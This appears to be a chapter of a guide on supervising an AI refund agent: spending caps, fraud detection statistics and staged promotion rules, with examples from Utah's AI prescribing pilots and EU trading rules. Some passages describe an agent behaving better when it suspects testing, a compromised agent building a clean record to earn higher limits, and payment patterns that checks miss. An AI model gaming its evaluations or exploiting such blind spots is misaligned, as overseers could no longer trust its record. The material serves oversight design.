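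Automatic release is risky if nobody is watching. *Right to History* (2026), a design for software that oversees agents, instead treats a missed deadline as a refusal. While an action waits, the software reserves its cost, and the agent can continue with other work. The retailer should reserve the money too. Otherwise the agent could queue $50,000 of refunds despite a $12,000 cap, and a supervisor who approved them all would exceed it.

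A hold also has to last longer than it takes to notice a problem and cancel the action. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a work on identity for agents that use blockchains, a $50,000 trade has to wait for 64 blocks, the units in which a blockchain records transactions. Withdrawing the agent's permission takes about 20 blocks, so the owner can stop the trade by acting at block 5 but not at block 50. A 24-hour hold on the retailer's refunds would be too short if it started on a Friday evening, because it would end before the supervisor returned on Monday.

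### Looking for patterns

The retailer can also look for behaviour that suggests splitting, such as a run of refunds just below $250. Srivastava and Paul's Agentic Commerce Bench gives an idea of how well this works. Its simulated sessions draw on figures from 1,647 real service operations and 1,068 real payments, and include 20 kinds of fraud or misbehaviour. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of honest sessions, the checks gave these results on a separate set:

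| What the session contained | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| honest purchases | 1,821 | 6.5% |
| payments split to stay below a limit | 30 | 53% |
| payments that rotated among recipients | 27 | 0% |
| payments spread over several services | 35 | 6% |

In two repeats with new simulated agents and thresholds, the checks flagged 7.6% and 7.2% of honest sessions. The figures for misbehaviour are much less certain, with a margin of about 19 percentage points for a group of 30. The true rate for split payments could be from about 34% to 72%. The checks flagged none of the 27 sessions with rotating recipients, but the true rate could be as high as about 11%. They flagged payments spread over services no more often than honest purchases, so they gave no useful warning.

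A shared total would count all three kinds of payment correctly because it includes every payment, regardless of recipient or service. Pattern checks are therefore most useful for losses too small to reach the cap, and even there they miss a lot. They did much better with accidents, catching 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice for the same thing without a fraudster involved.

Sometimes an agent's written reasoning shows that it plans to split a payment. Srivastava and Paul tested a sentence in which an agent proposed three payments to stay under a limit. A language model used as a judge scored it 0.95 out of 1 for suspicion, while garak, a security scanner that looks for known ways of manipulating models, scored it zero. But the judge also flagged 13% of honest reasoning, and checking the reasoning works only if the agent writes down its plan.

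Someone then has to review the flagged sessions, which can cost more than the fraud. Srivastava and Paul assume a review costs $1, about 143 times the median payment of $0.007 in the real data. On their test sessions, the checks cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. Even at ten cents a review, the system would cost more than the payments it protected. They estimate that it breaks even at a median payment of about five cents. Below that, a person can afford to examine an agent only once enough evidence has built up against it, not after each suspicious payment.

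The retailer doesn't have this problem, since its refunds average $50. If similar checks flagged 6.5% of its 200 daily refunds, a supervisor would review 13 a day, at a total cost of $13.

Adding separate checks could quickly increase the number of refunds the supervisor has to review. Srivastava and Paul's seven checks each flagged 10% on their own but 47% together. At that rate, the supervisor would have 94 refunds a day to review. Seven fully independent checks would do slightly worse, flagging 52% of honest refunds (1 − 0.9^7). To keep their combined rate at 10%, each could flag only about 1.5%.

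### A slow leak

Suppose fraudsters take $500 a day in refunds that look ordinary. The average daily total rises from $10,000 to $10,500, well below the $12,000 cap. Daily totals usually vary by about $1,000 (one standard deviation), which hides the increase at first.

Over n days, the leak adds 500n dollars to the total. The random variation grows more slowly, to 1,000 × √n dollars, because high and low days partly cancel out. A common threshold for an alarm is three standard deviations, which chance alone would exceed about once in 740 tries. The leak reaches it when:

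```
500 × n = 3 × 1,000 × √n
     √n = 6
      n = 36 days
```

By then the retailer has lost $18,000. In general, with a leak of L dollars a day and a standard deviation of σ, the loss by that point is 9σ²/L. A slower leak therefore costs more before it stands out:

| Wrongful refunds a day | Days to reach three standard deviations | Lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 | $9,000 |
| $500 | 36 | $18,000 |
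| $250 | 144 | $36,000 |
| $100 | 900 | $90,000 |

These figures are optimistic because they apply only if the retailer knows the normal level exactly and starts counting on the day the leak begins. If it estimates the normal level from the previous 90 days, the error in that estimate raises the detection time from 36 days to 60 and the loss to $30,000. With 36 or fewer days of earlier records, the leak does not stand out by three standard deviations however long it lasts. Seasonal changes in demand make it even harder to detect.

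A cap over a longer period limits the loss even if nobody notices the leak. Honest refunds over 30 days average $300,000, with a standard deviation of about $5,500. A 30-day cap of $311,000 would be two standard deviations above average, like the $12,000 daily cap. Fraudsters could then take about $11,000 a month on average, instead of the $60,000 that the daily cap allows. But one busy fortnight could use up the margin and block honest refunds for weeks. Mohammadi had a similar problem in the simulation. When the budget reset each period, attackers who spread their purchases over three periods got 72% of them through. A single budget for the whole time either shut the agents down or had no effect. The retailer would do better to use the $311,000 as a trigger for an investigation than as a hard cap.

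It can also look at a smaller group of refunds with less variation. Suppose the fraudsters claim that their parcels never arrived, and honest claims of this kind come to 20 a day, or $1,000, with a standard deviation of about $316. The same $500 leak would stand out among them in about four days, after a loss of $2,000.

The most reliable method is to check individual refunds against the orders and the warehouse's record of returned parcels. Fraudsters receive about ten of the 210 refunds that the agent now pays each day, at $50 each. If an employee checks 20 refunds chosen at random each day, there is a 64% chance of finding a wrongful one on the first day and a 95% chance within three days, by which time the fraud has cost $1,500. One wrongful refund could be an ordinary mistake, so the retailer might wait a week before drawing conclusions. The employee would then have found about seven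 wrongful refunds in 140 checks. If the usual error rate is 1 in 200, ordinary mistakes would account for fewer than one.

At $1 a check, this costs $20 a day. It works faster because the employee compares each refund with what the customer was owed, so variation in legitimate refunds doesn't matter. If the warehouse records are electronic, software can check every refund against them, not just a sample. If a person has to do it, the sample must come from all refunds, not just those flagged by other checks, because a slow leak consists mostly of refunds that looked normal.

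## How is an agent moved from dry run to full live operation?

To move its agent from dry run to live operation in stages, the retailer has to decide what the agent may do at each stage, how much evidence to require before advancing it, and what should send it back to an earlier stage.

### The usual stages

Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, describe four levels of freedom for agents in a company. At the "shadow" level, the agent drafts actions but never carries them out. At "assist", a person approves each draft. At "autonomous-sampled", the agent acts alone and a person checks a sample of what it did. At "full", it acts freely and someone audits the records later. The retailer could adapt these levels as follows:

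| Stage | Who decides on a refund | Limits | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | an employee, while the agent only proposes | no money moves | 3,000 proposals checked, none wrong (15 days) |
| Approval | a supervisor, who sees the agent's proposal | the usual caps | 1,000 refunds paid without a fault (5 days) |
| Small caps | the agent, with every refund checked the next day | $50 per refund, $3,500 a day | 3,000 refunds checked, none wrong (24 days) |
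| Full caps | the agent, with 20 random refunds checked a day | $250 per refund, 40 an hour, $12,000 a day | none, because this is the ceiling |

In shadow mode, the employee should decide without seeing the agent's proposal, since someone who has just read "$40" will probably find $40 reasonable. Software compares the two decisions, and when they differ, a second employee has to find out which was right. If employees make one mistake in 200 refunds, 3,000 cases will contain about 15 human errors, which would count against the agent without this review. The second employee should also check some cases where the agent and the first employee agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

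The approval stage tests what shadow mode can't, such as how the agent handles a real "pending" reply from the payment service. In the small-caps stage, refunds above $50 still need a supervisor's approval, so the agent pays about 126 refunds a day by itself.

A gradual installation counts as staged go-live only if it limits what the new software can do. Knight Capital installed its trading software on a few servers at a time over several days, but the software didn't handle any of the new orders until the morning it failed. One server still had the old code, and its first real test was at full scale.

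### Why freedom belongs to a skill

An agent's good record at one task is weak evidence that it will do well at another. Larsen and Moghaddam therefore set the level of autonomy for each skill, not for the whole agent. In their example, a sales agent decides by itself which customers are worth pursuing, but can only draft contract negotiations. They would require approval for some actions, such as refunds above a threshold, however good the agent's record is.

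The refund agent needs at least two skills. It can check a claim for a returned parcel against the warehouse's records, but when a customer says a parcel never arrived, it has little besides the customer's word. A month of correct refunds for returned parcels wouldn't show that the agent can recognise a false claim of non-delivery.

Each skill also needs its own evidence, which takes longer to collect. Claims about missing parcels come in at 20 a day, so collecting 3,000 would take 150 days. The retailer would have to accept a weaker test for that skill or leave it at the approval stage for months.

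The company Doctronic has an AI that renews prescriptions in the US state of Utah. According to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a commentary by the law firm Dinsmore, physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system can renew drugs of that class on its own. After that, they review a random sample of about 10% of renewals.

### Rules for promotion and demotion

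Larsen and Moghaddam leave open how results should change an agent's level, except that only a person may raise it, while ordinary software may lower it after a severe failure. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose more exact rules. They divide an agent's outputs for one skill into equal batches and calculate the correction rate, the share of outputs in each batch that a person had to correct. After an initial period of observation, the agent moves up a level only if:

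1. its correction rate is lower than it was three batches earlier;
2. the rate is at or below a fixed threshold;
3. enough outputs reach an acceptable quality score, if the principal has a reliable way to score them;
4. a person authorises the move, and the system records this.

The system demotes the agent automatically if the correction rate passes a second threshold, or if the cases look too unlike the ones it has handled before. To move up again, the agent must meet all the conditions afresh and receive a new authorisation. Demotion should be easier than promotion because a mistaken demotion takes up some staff time, whereas a mistaken promotion can cost up to the new cap.

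The first condition needs changing. An agent that made no errors in either batch can't show a lower rate in the second, so a retailer applying the condition strictly would never promote a faultless agent. The condition is also a weak test when errors are rare. With batches of 200 refunds and a steady average of one correction per batch, the agent would meet it by chance about a third of the time. Once the rate is below the threshold, it would be better to require only that the rate not rise.

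The retailer can choose the demotion threshold by calculating how often it would demote a reliable agent and how often it would miss an unreliable one. Suppose the agent returns to the approval stage when at least three of 200 checked refunds are wrong. An agent with a true error rate of 0.1% would be demoted in about one batch in 900, and an agent whose rate had risen to 2% would be demoted in about three batches out of four. One very large error should also be enough to demote the agent.

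There is little evidence yet on how well such rules work. Weber and Taneja ran a small trial with 40 to 60 prompts for each version, using another model to score the quality of the system's answers. They did not test whether the promotion rules led to promotion at the right time. Larsen and Moghaddam argue for a design but report no trial of it.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose the agent gets a share p of refunds wrong, and each mistake is independent of the others. The chance that n checked refunds contain no mistake is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

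```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
        p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n
```

A clean record of n cases would be quite surprising if the true rate were higher than 3/n. To lower this bound to 0.1%, or one wrong refund in 1,000, the retailer needs about 3,000 clean cases, which takes 15 days at 200 cases a day.

If the checks find some mistakes, the same method gives a higher bound:

| Wrong refunds found | Upper bound | Cases needed for a bound of 0.1% | Days |
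|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 | 15 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 7,800 | 39 |

A test that allows no mistakes rejects many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the retailer's limit, has only a 22% chance of processing 3,000 refunds without a mistake. If the retailer planned from the start to check 7,800 refunds and allow up to three mistakes, that agent would pass about 45% of the time.

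Restarting the count after a mistake is reasonable only after someone has found and fixed the cause, since the repaired agent is then different from the one that failed. If the count restarts after every mistake regardless, any agent will eventually complete a clean run of 3,000 cases. One with an error rate of exactly 0.1% would take about 19,000 cases on average, a little over three months.

Only checked cases count towards n. In the small-caps stage, the retailer could check 20 refunds a day instead of all 126, but 3,000 checks would then take 150 days instead of 24. At $1 each, the checks would cost $3,000 either way.

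### What a clean record misses

The bound counts mistakes without regard to their size. Only about 1.2% of refunds are between $200 and $250, so 3,000 cases include about 35 of them. Even if all 35 were correct, the error rate for refunds of that size could be over 8%. The retailer can get a better estimate by adding several hundred large refunds from last year's records to the shadow test. It can't choose cases to test for a fault that nobody has thought of. A fault that occurs once in 20,000 refunds has only a 14% chance of appearing in the first 3,000, so the caps have to limit the loss from faults the test misses.

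The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones and that mistakes are independent. Results from fifteen quiet days in March are weak evidence about the week after Christmas. If refunds come in groups of ten with a common cause, such as a faulty product, and the agent gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong, 3,000 refunds provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones. The bound is then 1%, ten times what the retailer believes.

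Fraudsters break both assumptions deliberately, because anyone who finds a wording that fools the agent will use it again. An agent can have an error rate of 0.1% with ordinary customers and 100% with that one message. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic had no serious safety incidents after about three months, but that a test by outside specialists found potential weaknesses under adversarial use. The office considers harm to typical users unlikely, which may well be right, but three months of ordinary use couldn't have revealed those weaknesses. The retailer should have someone try to cheat the agent before each promotion to the next stage.

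Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may come from a competent agent or from a reviewer who has stopped checking carefully. If the supervisor notices only half of the wrong refunds, the upper bound on the error rate after 3,000 clean cases is 0.2% instead of 0.1%, and if the supervisor notices none, there is no bound.

They recommend occasional seeded checks, in which the principal plants known errors among the real cases. The retailer could add two wrong proposals a day and have the enforcement point discard any that the supervisor approves. After 15 days, a supervisor who had caught all 30 could still be missing up to 10% of errors, by the same 3/n rule, but that would hardly change the bound on the agent's error rate. If the supervisor had caught only 15, the retailer would have good reason to repeat the test with someone else.

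An agent that suspects it is being tested may behave better in shadow mode than it will later, which is another reason to keep checking it after it goes live.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah uses the same kind of stages for AI that prescribes medicine. In a one-year pilot that ends in October 2027, an app from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, describes three stages:

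1. Two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. The app then prescribes directly for up to 500 patients, and a physician reviews every case afterwards.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the app has passed on to a person.

For the last stage, ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes weekly samples, but ABC News reports that the company's post describes a 10% sample each month. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state.

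Neither report gives an upper bound on the rate of serious harm, but the 3/n rule supplies one. The following is a calculation from the patient numbers, not a figure from Nolla or Utah:

| Record | Patients (n) | Serious harm could still affect up to |
|---|---|---|
| no serious adverse event in the first stage | 100 | 3% of patients |
| none by the 500th patient | 500 | 0.6% of patients |

Even these bounds are too low. Physicians approved everything in the first stage, so a clean record there reflects the work of both the app and two physicians. Only the second stage tests the app prescribing alone. If the 500 patients include the first 100, that leaves 400 for the second stage, and the bound is 0.75%. The agreement test is also loose. The app would pass if physicians disagreed with five of the first 100 prescriptions, but its true disagreement rate could then be as high as about 10%.

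A serious harm rate of 0.6%, or three patients in 500, would be unacceptable for an acne cream, so the numbers alone can't justify letting the app prescribe unsupervised. The app's narrow task is a better justification. According to ASCO AI in Oncology, the app can only choose from pre-approved treatments that are applied to the skin, and it doesn't treat severe acne. These restrictions limit the harm from a wrong prescription, even if the app is wrong more often than expected.

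A second pilot has stricter tests. The company Legion uses AI to renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce requires it to have physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and their agreement with the AI must exceed 98%. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, with a threshold of more than 99%, and then a random sample each month. Nine disagreements in 1,000 would pass, but by the same kind of calculation, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%, the state could allow no more than four disagreements.

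In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend Doctronic's pilot. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that physicians were still reviewing every renewal. This is a good defence of the first stage, but the board was worried about renewals that no doctor has checked, which begin only in later stages. For those stages, the state says that the company must first show consistent safety, that it must report every month, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot.

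### The EU's rule for trading algorithms

The EU has required a form of staged go-live for automated trading since 2018. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires investment firms to test their trading algorithms in an environment separate from their live trading environment. A person chosen by senior management must authorise each algorithm's deployment and each substantial update.

Under the rule on controlled deployment, the firm must also set limits before an algorithm goes live. These limits cover the number of financial instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and the number of trading venues it sends orders to. The retailer could similarly limit which refunds the agent handles, as well as how much money it can refund. For example, it could start the agent with one product category and one payment method, so that a fault specific to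 another category can't cause any loss yet.

The regulation gives no figures for these limits and no test for raising them, so a firm could comply with limits so high that they never block a trade. But the firm must still choose the numbers before the first order, when nobody is yet under pressure to raise a limit that has just blocked profitable trades.

### A ceiling that no record can raise

Promotion rules let an agent's record widen its freedom, so a principal needs to know how far this can go. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, offer a formal answer. When a user authorises an agent, the user fixes a ceiling B, which is the set of all effects the agent may ever have under that authorisation. The agent starts with some part of B. Software can narrow its authority at any time, but needs evidence to widen it, and then applies what Zhang and Zhang call a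 clamp:

```
authority in force = proposed authority ∩ B
```

The symbol ∩ keeps only what is in both sets. Suppose the retailer's ceiling allows only refunds of up to $250. If a promotion rule proposes refunds of up to $400 plus store credit, the clamp leaves refunds of up to $250 and no store credit. Only a new authorisation from the user can change B.

Zhang and Zhang prove that every effect the agent has then lies within a ceiling that a user issued, under four assumptions:

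1. Every action with an effect that matters passes through the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point's list of an action's effects includes everything the action really does.
3. All authority in force, including any that the agent passes to sub-agents, lies within a ceiling that a user issued.
4. The agent can't control the enforcement point.

The proof is that an action's real effects are among the listed effects, which are within the authority in force, which is within B. The mathematics is simple, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The second assumption fails, for example, if a refund also makes the shipping software buy a $6 return label that isn't on the enforcement point's list of effects.

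The theorem also limits which effects the agent can have, but not how many. Zhang and Zhang's design limits the number with a separate budget, but that budget counts actions, not money, so the retailer would still need its cumulative cap.

The main argument is about evidence that the agent produces itself, such as passed tests, a low error rate or a long clean history. An agent under an attacker's control could handle 3,000 refunds correctly to get higher caps, and then misuse them. A principal who relies on such evidence must therefore assume that the agent can reach the ceiling. If the ceiling is fixed, the guarantee still holds, because the principal has already accepted the loss possible at that level. But if a good enough record can also raise the ceiling, the real limit is the highest level that the agent can earn through its own conduct.

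Evidence from the agent still reduces the expected loss from honest mistakes below the ceiling, since a careless agent will probably fail the early tests. To get a guarantee tighter than the ceiling, the principal has to make promotion depend on something the agent can't produce, such as an outside evaluation or a person's signature. Until the supervisor signs off the last stage, the refund agent's limit without approval is $3,500 a day, whatever its record.

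A signature can formally meet this condition but add very little. If the supervisor signs because a dashboard shows 3,000 clean refunds, and the agent supplied the dashboard's figures, the agent has in effect approved its own promotion. The supervisor should check the refunds against the warehouse's and payment service's own records before deciding.

Zhang and Zhang point out another weakness, that earned freedom tends to rise and stay high. They suggest withdrawing any permission the agent hasn't used for a while. If the retailer's agent had paid no refunds for missing parcels in two months, that skill would return to the approval stage. The agent could earn it back the same way as before, so the rule lowers the expected loss but not the worst case.

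### Changes that should send an agent back

The 3/n bound applies only to the agent that produced the record, doing the task it did then. Zhang and Zhang propose that each authorisation should list the changes it can survive. Any other change suspends it, even if the agent is still asking for small, permitted actions. They describe six kinds of change that can make an old authorisation out of date. For the refund agent, the retailer might respond to them as follows:

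| Change | Why the old record may not apply | Response |
|---|---|---|
| new model or rewritten prompt | the agent may decide the same case differently | back to shadow mode |
| new tool, such as store credit | the tool has effects that nobody has tested | shadow mode for that tool |
| new task phase, such as sending emails it used to draft | mistakes now reach customers | approval for that phase |
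| new sub-agent | it has no record of its own | its own stages and a small budget |
| customers' messages saved in lasting memory | a planted instruction could affect later cases | approval until someone has reviewed the memory |
| changed enforcement point or approval rules | the limits themselves may have stopped working | halt until someone has tested them |

A new task phase is the easiest of these to overlook because the agent itself doesn't have to change. Zhang and Zhang give the example of a coding agent that moves from editing and testing code to publishing it. The model, the tools and their settings stay the same, but a mistake now affects other people. A check only for new software versions would miss this.

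Not every change needs a full restart. The retailer should keep the 3,000 shadow cases and the correct decision for each. It can then run a new model on all of them in an afternoon and, if the results are good, go straight to a short approval stage. The replay can't replace live checks, though, because old cases won't include new kinds of fraud.

Outside events can also make an agent's record out of date. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent tested in calm markets. In a severe market disruption, the evidence from those tests no longer applies, so the system cuts the agent's limits, requires approval for each trade, or lets it only make recommendations. The system can lift these restrictions once suitable evidence exists. A product recall could make the refund agent's record out of date in the same way, because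 the claims would be very different from those in its shadow test.

Lowering an agent's level must also affect actions already waiting. In Shajari's example, the system approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and puts it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit and creates version 42 before the order goes out. The enforcement point refuses the old order, which needs a new approval. If the retailer cut its agent's refund limit from $250 to $50 without such a check, every queued refund above $50 would still go out. Shajari tested this with scripted scenarios and a simulated broker, which shows that the mechanism works but not how often it would prevent a loss.

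### How users widen agents' freedom in practice

Many people seem to give an agent more freedom as they get used to it, without a formal test. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to have moved from approving every step to watching and intervening when something looks wrong. That change is similar to moving from the approval stage to sampled review, though the users didn't count errors first.

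These figures don't show that the users judged well. People who had bad experiences may have stopped using the agent before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group. Programmers can also undo most of an agent's work, so relying on interruptions is less risky for them than it would be for the retailer.

### Is staging too slow?

The retailer's plan takes 44 days to reach full caps. If the retailer changed the agent's model every two months and restarted the plan each time, the agent would run at full caps for only about 16 days in every 60.

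The delay costs money too. Suppose an employee needs five minutes for a refund and costs $30 an hour, so that handling 200 refunds costs $500 a day:

| Stage | Extra cost per day | Days | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (employees do all the work) | $500 | 15 | $7,500 |
| Approval (30 seconds for each refund) | $50 | 5 | $250 |
| Small caps (74 approvals and 126 checks) | about $145 | 24 | about $3,500 |

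Staging costs the retailer about $11,000 in total, close to the $12,000 it could lose in one bad day at full caps. Staging roughly pays for itself if it prevents one such day, but if the agent would have worked properly from the start, the retailer gets only reassurance for its money.

The later days of shadow mode are the hardest to justify. The first 300 clean cases take a day and a half and bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1%. The next 2,700 take 13.5 days, cost $6,750 and bring it down to 0.1%. Even if the agent's true error rate were 1%, the difference between that and 0.1% would be only about $90 a day in wrong refunds, so the extra testing would take 75 days to pay for itself.

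The retailer can collect nearly the same evidence more cheaply, because a supervisor in the approval stage also judges every proposal, at a tenth of the cost. If the retailer cut shadow mode to three days and extended the approval stage to 17, it would check as many proposals in the same 20 days and save $5,400. The supervisor would see each proposal before forming their own judgment and might agree too easily, so the seeded checks would matter more.

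For prescriptions, the argument against staging is that patients have to wait for care. Nolla's chief executive argues that AI can treat people who would otherwise get no treatment. Utah's experience partly supports this argument. Doctronic's pilot there began in January 2026, and in July ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The state has little evidence of benefits so far because it scheduled most of those measurements for the later stages, so a slow first stage also delays the evidence that might justify moving faster.

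But patients can already get their refills during the first stage. The stage mainly takes up doctors' time, as the retailer's approval stage takes up a supervisor's. The objection that staging is slow is much stronger against shadow mode, where nobody benefits from the agent's work, than against stages in which the agent does real work under supervision.

How quickly a principal can safely promote an agent also depends on how quickly it can reverse the decision. Larsen and Moghaddam want a company to be able to return a skill to shadow mode and go back to its earlier tools on the same day, and to practise this before giving agents to a second department. The retailer could practise during the small-caps stage by switching the agent off one morning without warning and checking whether employees can handle the day's 200 refunds themselves.
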